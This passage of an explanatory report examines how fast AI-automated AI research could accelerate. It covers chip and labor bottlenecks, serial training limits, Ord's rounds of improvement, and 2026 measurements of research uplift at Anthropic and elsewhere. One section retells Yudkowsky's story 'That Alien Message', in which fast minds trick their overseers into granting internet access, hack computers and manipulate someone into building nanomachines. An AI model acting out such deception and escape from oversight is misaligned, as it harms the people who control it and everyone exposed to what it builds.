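| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of chip prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
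| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results with different chip prices as qualitatively similar, but the estimate of 0.89 is below 1. Taken literally, it would mean that labor and chips are weak complements and that research effort has a high ceiling. The estimate from 2020 onwards is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin.

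More observations of the same kind would be of limited help. Over the decade, computing power per employee kept rising. A software intelligence explosion would sharply reduce it, with hundreds or thousands of times as much labor for each chip. No company has ever done research under those conditions, so either estimate requires an enormous extrapolation.

### Whether small experiments are enough

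Tom Davidson, whose summary of this debate Whitfill and Wu recommend, doubts that chips would be so limiting. He and Eth argue that AI researchers could learn more from small runs, which in the large-experiments version would mean a higher x. Whitfill and Wu hold x constant, in effect assuming that AI researchers extrapolate no better than people. If x instead doubled every time software quality doubled, the number of useful experiments would grow as fast as the AI workforce, and a fixed supply of chips would no longer limit the loop.

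Eth and Davidson also argued that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. This helps if the experiment only has to reach a fixed level of ability. But as Chan and colleagues point out, the same improvement also reduces the computing power needed to train leading models. If a company uses that saving to train a better leading model and then needs experiments close to the new standard, it can run no more of them than before.

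Predictions from small runs, like OpenAI's for GPT-4, work best when the method stays the same and only the size changes. To find better methods, researchers have to know whether a new method will keep its advantage in a much larger run, which is harder to predict. Two methods that perform about equally well in small runs can perform very differently in large ones.

In *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that such differences account for much of the past progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues' account of those results, training methods improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for models at the leading scale. Over ten years, those rates would compound to gains of roughly 58-fold and 9,500-fold. When the improvement is compared with the growth of OpenAI's staff, r is about 0.5 at small scale, which is below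 the threshold, but 1.1 at large scale, which is above it.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what this could mean when the stock of chips stops growing. Suppose an AI's ability equals its training computing power multiplied by either its software quality or its training computing power again, whichever is smaller. If training computing power is 100, raising software quality from 20 to 100 increases ability from 2,000 to 10,000. Researchers could still invent better algorithms after that, but those algorithms wouldn't increase ability until the company got more chips.

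The same history has a more hopeful explanation. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale and little reason to look for ones that make the most of small runs. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have the opposite incentive. Cunningham and colleagues note that academic laboratories, which have far fewer chips, already look for small-scale methods to some extent. Nobody knows how many good ones remain, and the historical record can't settle it because leading companies never had to search for them.

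### Training data and the tasks left to people

Models also need training data, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. Human demonstrations may not fill the gap, because people will struggle to demonstrate tasks they can't do. Developers have found a partial substitute in mathematics and programming, where a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check.

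How much this shortage matters depends on where past software gains came from. According to the AI researcher Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. Filtering the text used in the main training run probably gives a one-time gain. Later refinement uses specially made tasks and feedback, which AI systems could help produce, so those gains may continue for longer. Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data, in which case the shortage would matter less.

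A data shortage could also make progress uneven. AI might keep getting better at optimizing algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without improving much at work that is slow or expensive to check. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration limited to easily checked skills is more likely in the near term than a general one. It could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while messier fields hardly changed. They add that the narrow systems might discover more efficient ways of learning, which would spread the gains to other kinds of work.

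Tasks that AI can't do limit research much as chips do. In Tadepalli's model, the limit depends on the share of research tasks that only people can do and on how well one task can replace another (the elasticity of substitution). With Tadepalli's central elasticity of 0.61, automating half the tasks can raise research output at most about sixfold, however much AI labor is available. Automating 90% raises the limit to about 370-fold, and 99% to over 100,000-fold. If one task can't replace another at all, these limits fall to twofold, tenfold and a hundredfold.

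These limits rise as AI learns new tasks, so the speed of automation matters as well as its extent. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of total research input would cut the share of tasks left to people by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the limit about 11-fold. That easily outpaces diminishing returns, but only if AI keeps automating the same fraction of the remaining work each time the length of the tasks it can complete doubles. The pattern would break if a few tasks took much longer to automate than the rest.

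Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a similar conclusion for the whole economy. Their model doesn't assume a fixed supply of chips. AI can speed up research on software, hardware and other technologies, and the extra output pays for more chips and more research. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in every other sector leads to infinite growth within six years, which is how such models represent an explosion.

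Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain the calculation for general readers in a column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. They estimate that if automation spreads evenly across all sectors, the threshold for explosive growth is only 13% of tasks. Automating 8% would double the economy's steady growth rate. A task in hardware research counts about ten times as much towards the threshold as a task in producing ordinary goods, because returns have diminished more slowly in hardware.

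The 13% threshold and the six-year figure assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between human and machine labor. That rules out bottlenecks, because enough machine labor can always compensate for scarce human labor. With a lower elasticity, the tasks that still need humans limit what extra AI workers can add, and growth gradually slows. Davidson and colleagues think the real economy does have such bottlenecks. They show that automating new tasks fast enough can offset them, but they don't know whether automation will be that fast. An economy just above the threshold might still take decades to reach very high growth.

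More chips would relieve the shortage that Whitfill and Wu studied, but if software progress needs more chips, the speed of the takeoff will depend partly on how fast construction goes.

### Experiments that could settle the elasticity

Cunningham and colleagues split the loop into three measurable parts: how much software quality improves with research effort, how much research effort increases with AI ability, and how much ability increases with software quality. Progress sustains itself if their product exceeds 1. Using the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index as their measure of ability, they put the first part at about 1 and the third at about 6.5. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which gives their threshold of 15% more research productivity per point on the index. A shortage of chips for experiments would lower this second part, for which they have almost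 no direct evidence.

One small test suggests that it can fall quickly. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars on AI and chips. Spending on human labor produced gains for longer, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% speedup. The agents' curve comes from a single run on a single task, and we can't tell from it whether they ran short of ideas or of experiments.

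The most direct test would be a randomized experiment inside an AI company. Ho and Whitfill suggested randomizing computing budgets, and Cunningham and colleagues would also randomize each team's labor. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labor instead of human labor. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both doubled.

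Small changes in labor would reveal little, however, because their effects would be hard to tell apart in noisy research results. In the first table above, doubling labor raises research effort by 37% when ρ is −0.5 and by 46% when it is 0.5. With a hundred times the labor, the gains would be about 3-fold and 30-fold, respectively. No company could hire a hundred times as many people for a test, but it could run a hundred times as many AI agents on a fixed budget of experiments. The agents would need to be good enough to stand in for researchers, or the test would measure their weaknesses instead.

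Companies would also need to repeat the test at several model sizes, because Whitfill and Wu assume in only one of the two versions of their model that larger models need larger experiments. The baseline version is closer to the truth if the number of useful discoveries per unit of computing power stays constant as the leading models grow, and the large-experiments version is closer if that number falls in proportion to their size. Checking whether improvements found in small runs still work in large ones, as Ho and Whitfill propose, would help to explain the result.

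Companies could publish some useful figures without running any experiment, such as how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents. In a note for METR on the Cunningham paper, Whitfill and Cunningham write that they don't find the evidence overwhelming for any of the proposed bottlenecks, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

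## AI researchers that think faster than people, and the steps they cannot shorten

Thinking faster and having more AI researchers are different advantages with different limits. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways machines could outdo people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many ordinary minds whose combined output far exceeds that of any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much cleverer.

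Bostrom thought that an AI with an advantage in speed, numbers or quality of thought could eventually develop the other two, but each suits different work. Numbers help most when a problem splits into independent parts. Speed helps when each step depends on the one before, and quality helps when an ordinary mind would never find the next step. The difference also matters for the software feedback loop. In Tadepalli's model, capability gains add no labor, so they can't sustain even exponential growth on their own.

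### Two million copies, each nine times as fast

The estimate by Chan and colleagues that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers combines number with speed:

10^13 tokens a day / (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researcher-days a day

The figure of half a million tokens per researcher-day comes from a test of AI research skills and could be ten times too high or too low. To calculate how many copies would run at once, we also need to know how fast each copy generates tokens.

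Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* profiles a model that Anthropic released in September 2026 and gives its speed as about 62 tokens a second. If a person's eight-hour working day is equivalent to half a million tokens, the model would finish the same work in 2.2 hours, or 3.6 times as fast. Since it can also work around the clock, it would complete about 11 researcher-days of work per calendar day. Artificial Analysis lists a top speed of 54 tokens a second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which works out to about nine researcher-days.

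One copy of GPT-6 Astra can therefore write about 4.7 million tokens a day, so producing ten trillion tokens a day would take about 2.1 million copies. OpenAI's 20 million researchers would be two million copies, each working about nine times as fast as a person.

The speed advantage is a rough guess because it depends on how many tokens a day's research takes. If it takes 5 million, Fable 5.1 needs 22 hours and barely keeps up with one person. If it takes 50,000, the model finishes in 13 minutes and does more than 100 researcher-days of work a day. The half-million figure is how much models wrote during the test, and they may need to write more or less than that to match an expert. The calculation also assumes that a model never stops writing, but in practice it often has to wait for code to run.

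A developer can also run fewer copies of a model at a higher speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price per token. If the model's normal speed is the same as Fable 5.1's, fast mode would let one copy do about 27 researcher-days of work a day. If the price is higher because each token takes twice as much chip time, the same chips would produce half as much work in total. Fast mode is therefore more useful when everyone is waiting for one long chain of reasoning than when the work can easily be split among copies.

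### Half a billion years in three days

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) imagines a far larger gap in speed. Its human characters, who have an average IQ of 140, live in a simulation that aliens run on a computer in a much slower universe. The aliens send them pictures by making stars flicker, one bit per second. Each picture takes about a month and a half to arrive, and the next one comes ten years later.

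The people work out the physics of the aliens' universe from these pictures. Eventually they persuade the aliens to give them internet access, break into computers, and trick somebody into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. Counting from the start of the conversation, this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the people, so the people live about 60 billion times as fast. At nine researcher-days per day, three days would produce less than a month of work.

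The people in the story are faster and cleverer than the aliens, and they have a whole civilisation of researchers. Yudkowsky's moral is about the quality of their thinking. In theory, each new bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how probable they are. He argues that human scientists are nowhere near this limit, and that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

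However, the people in the story still have to wait for data. After studying the first picture for ten years, they still have two possible theories of the alien universe. The second picture rules one out, and the third forces a major revision of the other. Later, while the aliens slowly teach them to communicate, most of the population goes into frozen storage and leaves nine geniuses in charge. Better thinking reduces the number of observations they need, but it can't make the next one arrive sooner. How far AI could do without laboratory experiments is a separate dispute.

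### A company with one week for a year's research

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies to estimate the value of speed in AI research. One is an ordinary AI company of the near future, the second has much less time and far fewer staff, and the third has much more of both. All three get the same total computing, measured in years of work by an H100, a widely used AI chip.

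| | Slowed company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at today's median for a leading AI company | Similar to today's mix | All among the world's best |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The automated company represents 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in a calendar year. The factor of 50 includes a factor of three for working around the clock. It also depends on them sharing information better than people do and handing easy tasks to weaker, faster models. Multiplying their number by their speed gives the equivalent of 10 million human researchers, half of Chan and colleagues' central estimate.

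Greenblatt and Lifland guess that the normal company would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what the slowed company achieves in its week. They see no special reason why extra labor should stop helping at today's combination of labor and chips. They therefore expect the automated company to be at least ten times as fast as the normal one, and their best guess is 20 times. By the same reasoning, anyone who expects chips to limit the automated company should expect the slowed company to do almost as well as the normal one, since the two have equal computing power.

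Greenblatt and Lifland try to correct for an asymmetry between the two comparisons. Extra staff become less useful as a company grows, so they give the slowed company only a fifth as many staff as the normal company, and the automated company 50 times as many as the normal company. They also concede that a week may be awkwardly short for people to get anything started, which would make the slowed company look worse than it should.

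A more serious difficulty is that companies have matched their staff to their chips. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times as much would hardly improve it. They doubt that AI research is like this, because the computing power it uses has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and the increases have remained useful.

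One commenter on the post objects that the number of experiments near the scale of leading models, which Whitfill and Wu used in their second estimate, didn't rise much. Someone suggests in reply that the automated company could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. The model would use perhaps a thousandth of the training compute, which the person replying equates to losing a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. The first commenter answers that researchers might never have developed reasoning models by experimenting on systems as weak as GPT-2.

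The comparison also leaves out one of the main limits on speed, the time a long training run takes. Given 50 years, the automated company could spend five of them on a single training job using 50,000 chips. A real company would have to finish the same job in about five weeks on 2.5 million chips, which is possible only if that many chips can usefully work on one job. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore this difference, so their tenfold and 20-fold estimates don't account for the delay from long training runs.

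### When half the time is waiting

Suppose researchers spend three months designing a new model and then wait three months for it to train. If they think ten times as fast, the design takes nine days and the project takes about 3.3 months instead of six. Even if the design took no time, training would still take three months, so faster thinking can at most double the project's speed.

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the general rule, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, to scientific research. If a fraction f of the work can go S times as fast, then

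overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

As S, the speedup of a fraction f of the work, grows, the overall speedup approaches 1/(1 − f). In Duraisamy's example, doing 40% of the work 90 times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.65 times as fast.

| Share of the original time spent waiting | Thought 10 times as fast | Thought 50 times as fast | Infinitely fast thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
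| 10% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 34 | 100 |

We can also use the formula to check Greenblatt and Lifland's estimates. If 50-fold speed were the automated company's only advantage, a tenfold acceleration would be possible only if waiting took up no more than about 8% of the normal company's time. For a 20-fold acceleration, the limit would be about 3%. More and better researchers could relax these limits only by finding ways to wait less.

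Fast researchers would probably find ways around some bottlenecks, since they could change the old plan. They could spend a subjective month choosing which experiment to run, or switch to methods that give quicker answers. Working on other projects while they wait would increase total output but wouldn't bring the first answer sooner. Duraisamy acknowledges that the formula is simplistic because it assumes that the bottlenecks stay the same. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones treats the strength of the bottlenecks as something to measure in each field, along with the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them.

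### Why more researchers may not shorten the wait

With two million copies available, a company might try to do everything at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why this works less well in research than in production. A manufacturer who doubles every input can double its output by repeating the same process, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because a discovery only needs to be made once.

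Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, shares Ho and Whitfill's objection that the usual models set no limit on how much research can happen at once. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Adding any number of today's engineers to its staff could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

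Trammell therefore caps useful research effort at the amount of labor and equipment that current tools can divide up and coordinate. Below that cap, useful effort equals the labor and equipment available. Trammell calls the tools parallelization technology. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is one example, and an accurate simulator that lets the robot factory's engineers test many changes at once would be another.

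The ceiling has two sources in AI research. First, experiments have what Trammell calls serial depth, because many calculations in a training run can't start until earlier ones finish. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but to finish any one of them sooner it needs faster chips or some other technical advance. Second, a million researchers have to coordinate, and they are useful only if they avoid repeating one another's work and can combine their results. Making each copy think faster eases the coordination problem somewhat, because fewer copies can do the same work, but it doesn't shorten the experiments.

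Whether the feedback loop still explodes depends on how quickly the ceiling on the number of researchers who can usefully work at once rises. If the ceiling keeps up with the AI workforce, it doesn't affect the loop. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but still outpaces the growing difficulty of research, progress accelerates less sharply. If it only just offsets that difficulty, automation may bring faster growth, but the growth rate won't keep rising. In Forethought's model, with returns to research effort of 1.4, the ceiling has to rise by more than about 64% each time software quality doubles for progress to keep accelerating.

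Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises on the number of researchers who can usefully work on a problem at once. Trammell expects a large one-time jump when AI takes over research, because new copies can start with everything their predecessors have learned, without years of education. But copies of today's models share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. More varied AI researchers may be possible later, since developers can alter a neural network much more easily than a brain. To measure the ceiling, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time and finding the point at which extra agents stop helping.

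*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) takes a more extreme position. It treats routine work, such as adjusting settings, as something many agents can share, but new insights as a serial process that extra agents don't speed up at all. This seems too strong, because separate copies can pursue different ideas and any one of them might succeed. The claim is more convincing where each insight depends on the last. Even then, an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of such work in less than four days, so a takeoff that seemed slow to the AI would still look very fast to people.

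### Improvement in rounds

Ord applies the same concern about waiting to the feedback loop. In the continuous models, every small improvement immediately helps produce the next. When r is above 1, software quality then reaches infinity at a definite date (a vertical asymptote). In reality, an improvement has to go into a new system before that system can do better research, so progress comes in steps.

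Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to matter to a listener, but a step in AI development can last months or years.

If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so software quality can't reach infinity by then. An asymptote requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation times T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on must add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. The improvements must also add up to an unlimited total, but they needn't get larger from one round to the next.

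Progress reaches an asymptote only if generation times shrink fast enough. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is two years. But there is no asymptote if the generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, because their total grows without limit.

An example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff shows how such a series could arise. In 1985, Solomonoff imagined AI systems doing all the work needed to keep computers getting faster. Suppose the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run on computers that are twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months:

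2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After four years, computing speed would be infinite. This assumes that higher serial speed lets each generation of researchers do the same amount of work in half the time, and that nothing else takes any time. Ord points out that faster chips have needed more and more labor and capital, and that producing each new generation of chips also takes time.

Suppose the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, and one of those years is spent building a factory, a step that never gets shorter. If the remaining work takes half as long each time, the doublings would take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, approaching one year. Computing speed would end up doubling about once a year instead of once every two years, but it would not become infinite in a finite time.

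### Growth after the rounds stop shrinking

Even if each round has a minimum length, growth can be enormous. In the table below, the first column follows Solomonoff's series. In the second, rounds never take less than three months, and in the third, they always take two years. Each figure is computing speed as a multiple of its starting level.

| Years since the start | No minimum | Three-month minimum | Always two years |
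|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 | 4 |
| 5 | | 512 | 4 |
| 6 | | 8,192 | 8 |

The first two columns are practically indistinguishable for the first three and a half years. After that, the three-month minimum doubling time prevents infinite growth but still allows 16-fold growth every year.

Ord considers a pattern like the middle column quite plausible for AI. At first, human researchers set the pace and growth is roughly exponential. As AI takes over, the generation time falls towards machine speeds and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, progress levels off as the systems approach a ceiling, which might be well below the limits of intelligence. For example, the available data might lack what a system needs to learn certain skills,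 or neural networks might be a poor way to use computing power.

If the gains also get larger from round to round, growth is faster still. For example, rounds might take three months each, with the first doubling software quality, the second quadrupling it, the third multiplying it by eight and the fourth by 16. Software would then be 1,024 times better after one year and, if the pattern continued, almost 70 billion times better after two. Ord expects this kind of growth, faster than exponential but never infinite, whenever gains increase quickly enough and the time per round can't fall to zero.

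An asymptote doesn't guarantee fast progress. In one of Ord's examples, the generation time shrinks only very slightly faster than in the series of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on. This is just enough to produce an asymptote, but if the first generation takes a year, the asymptote is about a century away. If AI instead made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. Ord thinks this alone could be dangerously fast.

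Some quantities can also reach infinity without anything strange happening. Engineers often measure the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. If an AI system stops making mistakes on one kind of task, this average becomes infinite, although the system's success rate has only risen to 100%. The system may still be worse than people at everything else.

### Retraining every new model

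How short the rounds of improvement can get depends on which part of the system AI is improving. In Ord's examples, a round takes decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, months for better pretraining, and seconds for changes to the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. The fastest rounds affect only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher. A model that keeps rewriting its own tools will probably run out of useful changes unless the model itself improves too.

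Improving the model usually means another training run, which can currently last three months or more for the leading models. The example from Chan and colleagues, in which the pace of software progress rises tenfold in 17 months, assumes that every improvement helps the AI researchers immediately. If the company could upgrade its AI researchers only every three months, good ideas would keep getting harder to find between upgrades. With the other assumptions unchanged, the pace would pass ten times its starting level at the ninth upgrade, after 27 months. Retraining would therefore add about ten months, and the pace would no longer grow towards infinity by a fixed date, but there would still be an explosion.

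Tom Davidson responds to the retraining problem by arguing that training runs can get shorter too. If a new method makes training twice as efficient, the company can spend three months training a better model or six weeks training one as good as the old method would have produced in three months. According to Ord, Eth and Davidson also consider AI systems that repeatedly speed up both the training and the running of their successors. If that could go on forever, and fast enough, generation times would shrink towards zero and growth would have an asymptote after all. Eth and Davidson don't suggest that it could, and Ord expects training time to reach some minimum. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, using part of the software gains to shorten training barely changed the results.

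Cutting a 13-week training run to one week would require a 13-fold gain in efficiency, which would take about 17 months at the recent pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. The company would also have to give up the better models it could have trained with that gain. But it could then complete 52 rounds a year. If each round improved software by only 5%, software would improve more than 12-fold in a year, about twice the recent yearly gain in training efficiency.

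This works only if the new methods reduce the number of steps that must happen one after another. A method that lets more chips share each step saves time only until the work can't be divided any further. Chan and colleagues suggest another way to avoid long training runs: keep improving the same model through post-training. They add that nobody knows how far either approach can go.

Outsiders would struggle to judge the outcome from growth figures alone. In Ord's example, an AI measure grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year, but it would never reach a vertical asymptote. A few months of data aren't enough to tell how far generation times will fall. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning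 that follows.

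## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind measured in 2026

If AI already speeds up AI research, the companies that build the leading models should be the first to see it. In 2026, Anthropic measured code output and tested how well its model Claude does research, OpenAI released data on how well its models predict text, and Google DeepMind tracked an index of its models' abilities. By these measures, progress sped up at Anthropic and OpenAI, while Google DeepMind reported no significant change. The companies also had more chips each year and changed their training methods, so AI help is only one possible cause of the speedup.

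### Code and research tests at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The share of code Claude writes doesn't measure how much faster the work goes.

Output per person is more informative. The amount of code each engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times that level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Human review of the code has also become a bottleneck.

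In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Anthropic's model Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic suspects that the true figure was somewhat lower. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

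METR (2026) found that many developers now refuse to take part in a new trial because they don't want to work without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured speed-up too low. Some participants also run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to record how long they spend on each task. METR thinks AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

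Anthropic tested Claude's research skills more directly. In one test, the model has to make the code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so these figures don't carry over to real training runs.

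In another test, a team of Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

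Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So whether following Claude's advice would help overall depends on how often researchers go wrong.

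By Anthropic's count, the share of research work done with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that 26% took people no time and the rest went no faster, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, by the same rule that limits the gain from faster thinking.

### What eight times as much code is worth

The METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to work out how much more research an eightfold rise in code implies. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) defines researcher uplift as the factor by which people would have to speed up all their activities to gain as much as they do from AI. In the simplest version,

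U = M^β

where U is the uplift, M is the increase in code output and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI gives no help with anything except code.

The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If the two are harder to substitute than that, researchers who code faster soon have all the code they can use and spend their time on other work. Code output can then rise eightfold only if AI makes each hour of coding vastly more productive. If the two are easier to substitute, researchers spend most of the day coding, and a smaller gain per hour is enough to produce the eightfold rise.

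| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row, partly by coincidence. For elasticities near 1, the effect of a small change in elasticity is proportional to

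(ln M)² / 2 − ln M

which is zero when ln M is 2, so M is e², or about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be very close to that. In a further version, Kwa assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, mainly because they doubt that Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much useful code. AI tends to write longer programs for the same job. In METR's trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines with AI as without it. If AI code is 1.83 times as long, useful output rose only 4.4-fold, and Kwa's model gives an uplift of about 2. Nate Rush, also at METR, suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value.

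With Rush's numbers, roughly 2.7 times as much real code remains. The simple formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6, but the result now depends on the elasticity, ranging from 1.5 to 1.8 for elasticities between 0.5 and 2. All of these are below Kwa's threshold of 2.

Researchers may also write code because it has become more fun, or because their employer publishes charts of it. Much of the new code could be for products such as Claude Code, which bring in customers but don't necessarily advance research. Kwa replies that longer programs can't explain most of the increase. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and it has more than tripled since.

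Even a correct figure for researcher uplift would overstate the effect on AI progress, which also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of progress = (research labor)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With a fixed stock of chips, an uplift of 2.8 makes progress 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of 1.6 makes it 1.3 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. This may explain why Anthropic reported in April that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling, even though its engineers were merging several times as much code as before.

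### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measuring the models themselves avoids the problem of valuing code. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026. These staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

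The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues also used. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models therefore made about as much progress in one year as they would have made in two at the old pace. METR is less certain than that interval suggests and would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

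The result depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the lower number. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

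The index covers well-specified tasks, where it is clear whether an answer is right. METR doesn't know how closely progress on these tasks tracks progress on messier work. The newest models also get close to full marks on many of the tests, which makes further improvement harder to detect.

Outsiders can't check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the redacted material. Economists need estimates of algorithmic progress to calculate r, the returns to research effort, for a leading company. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

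The figure of about two matters for Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

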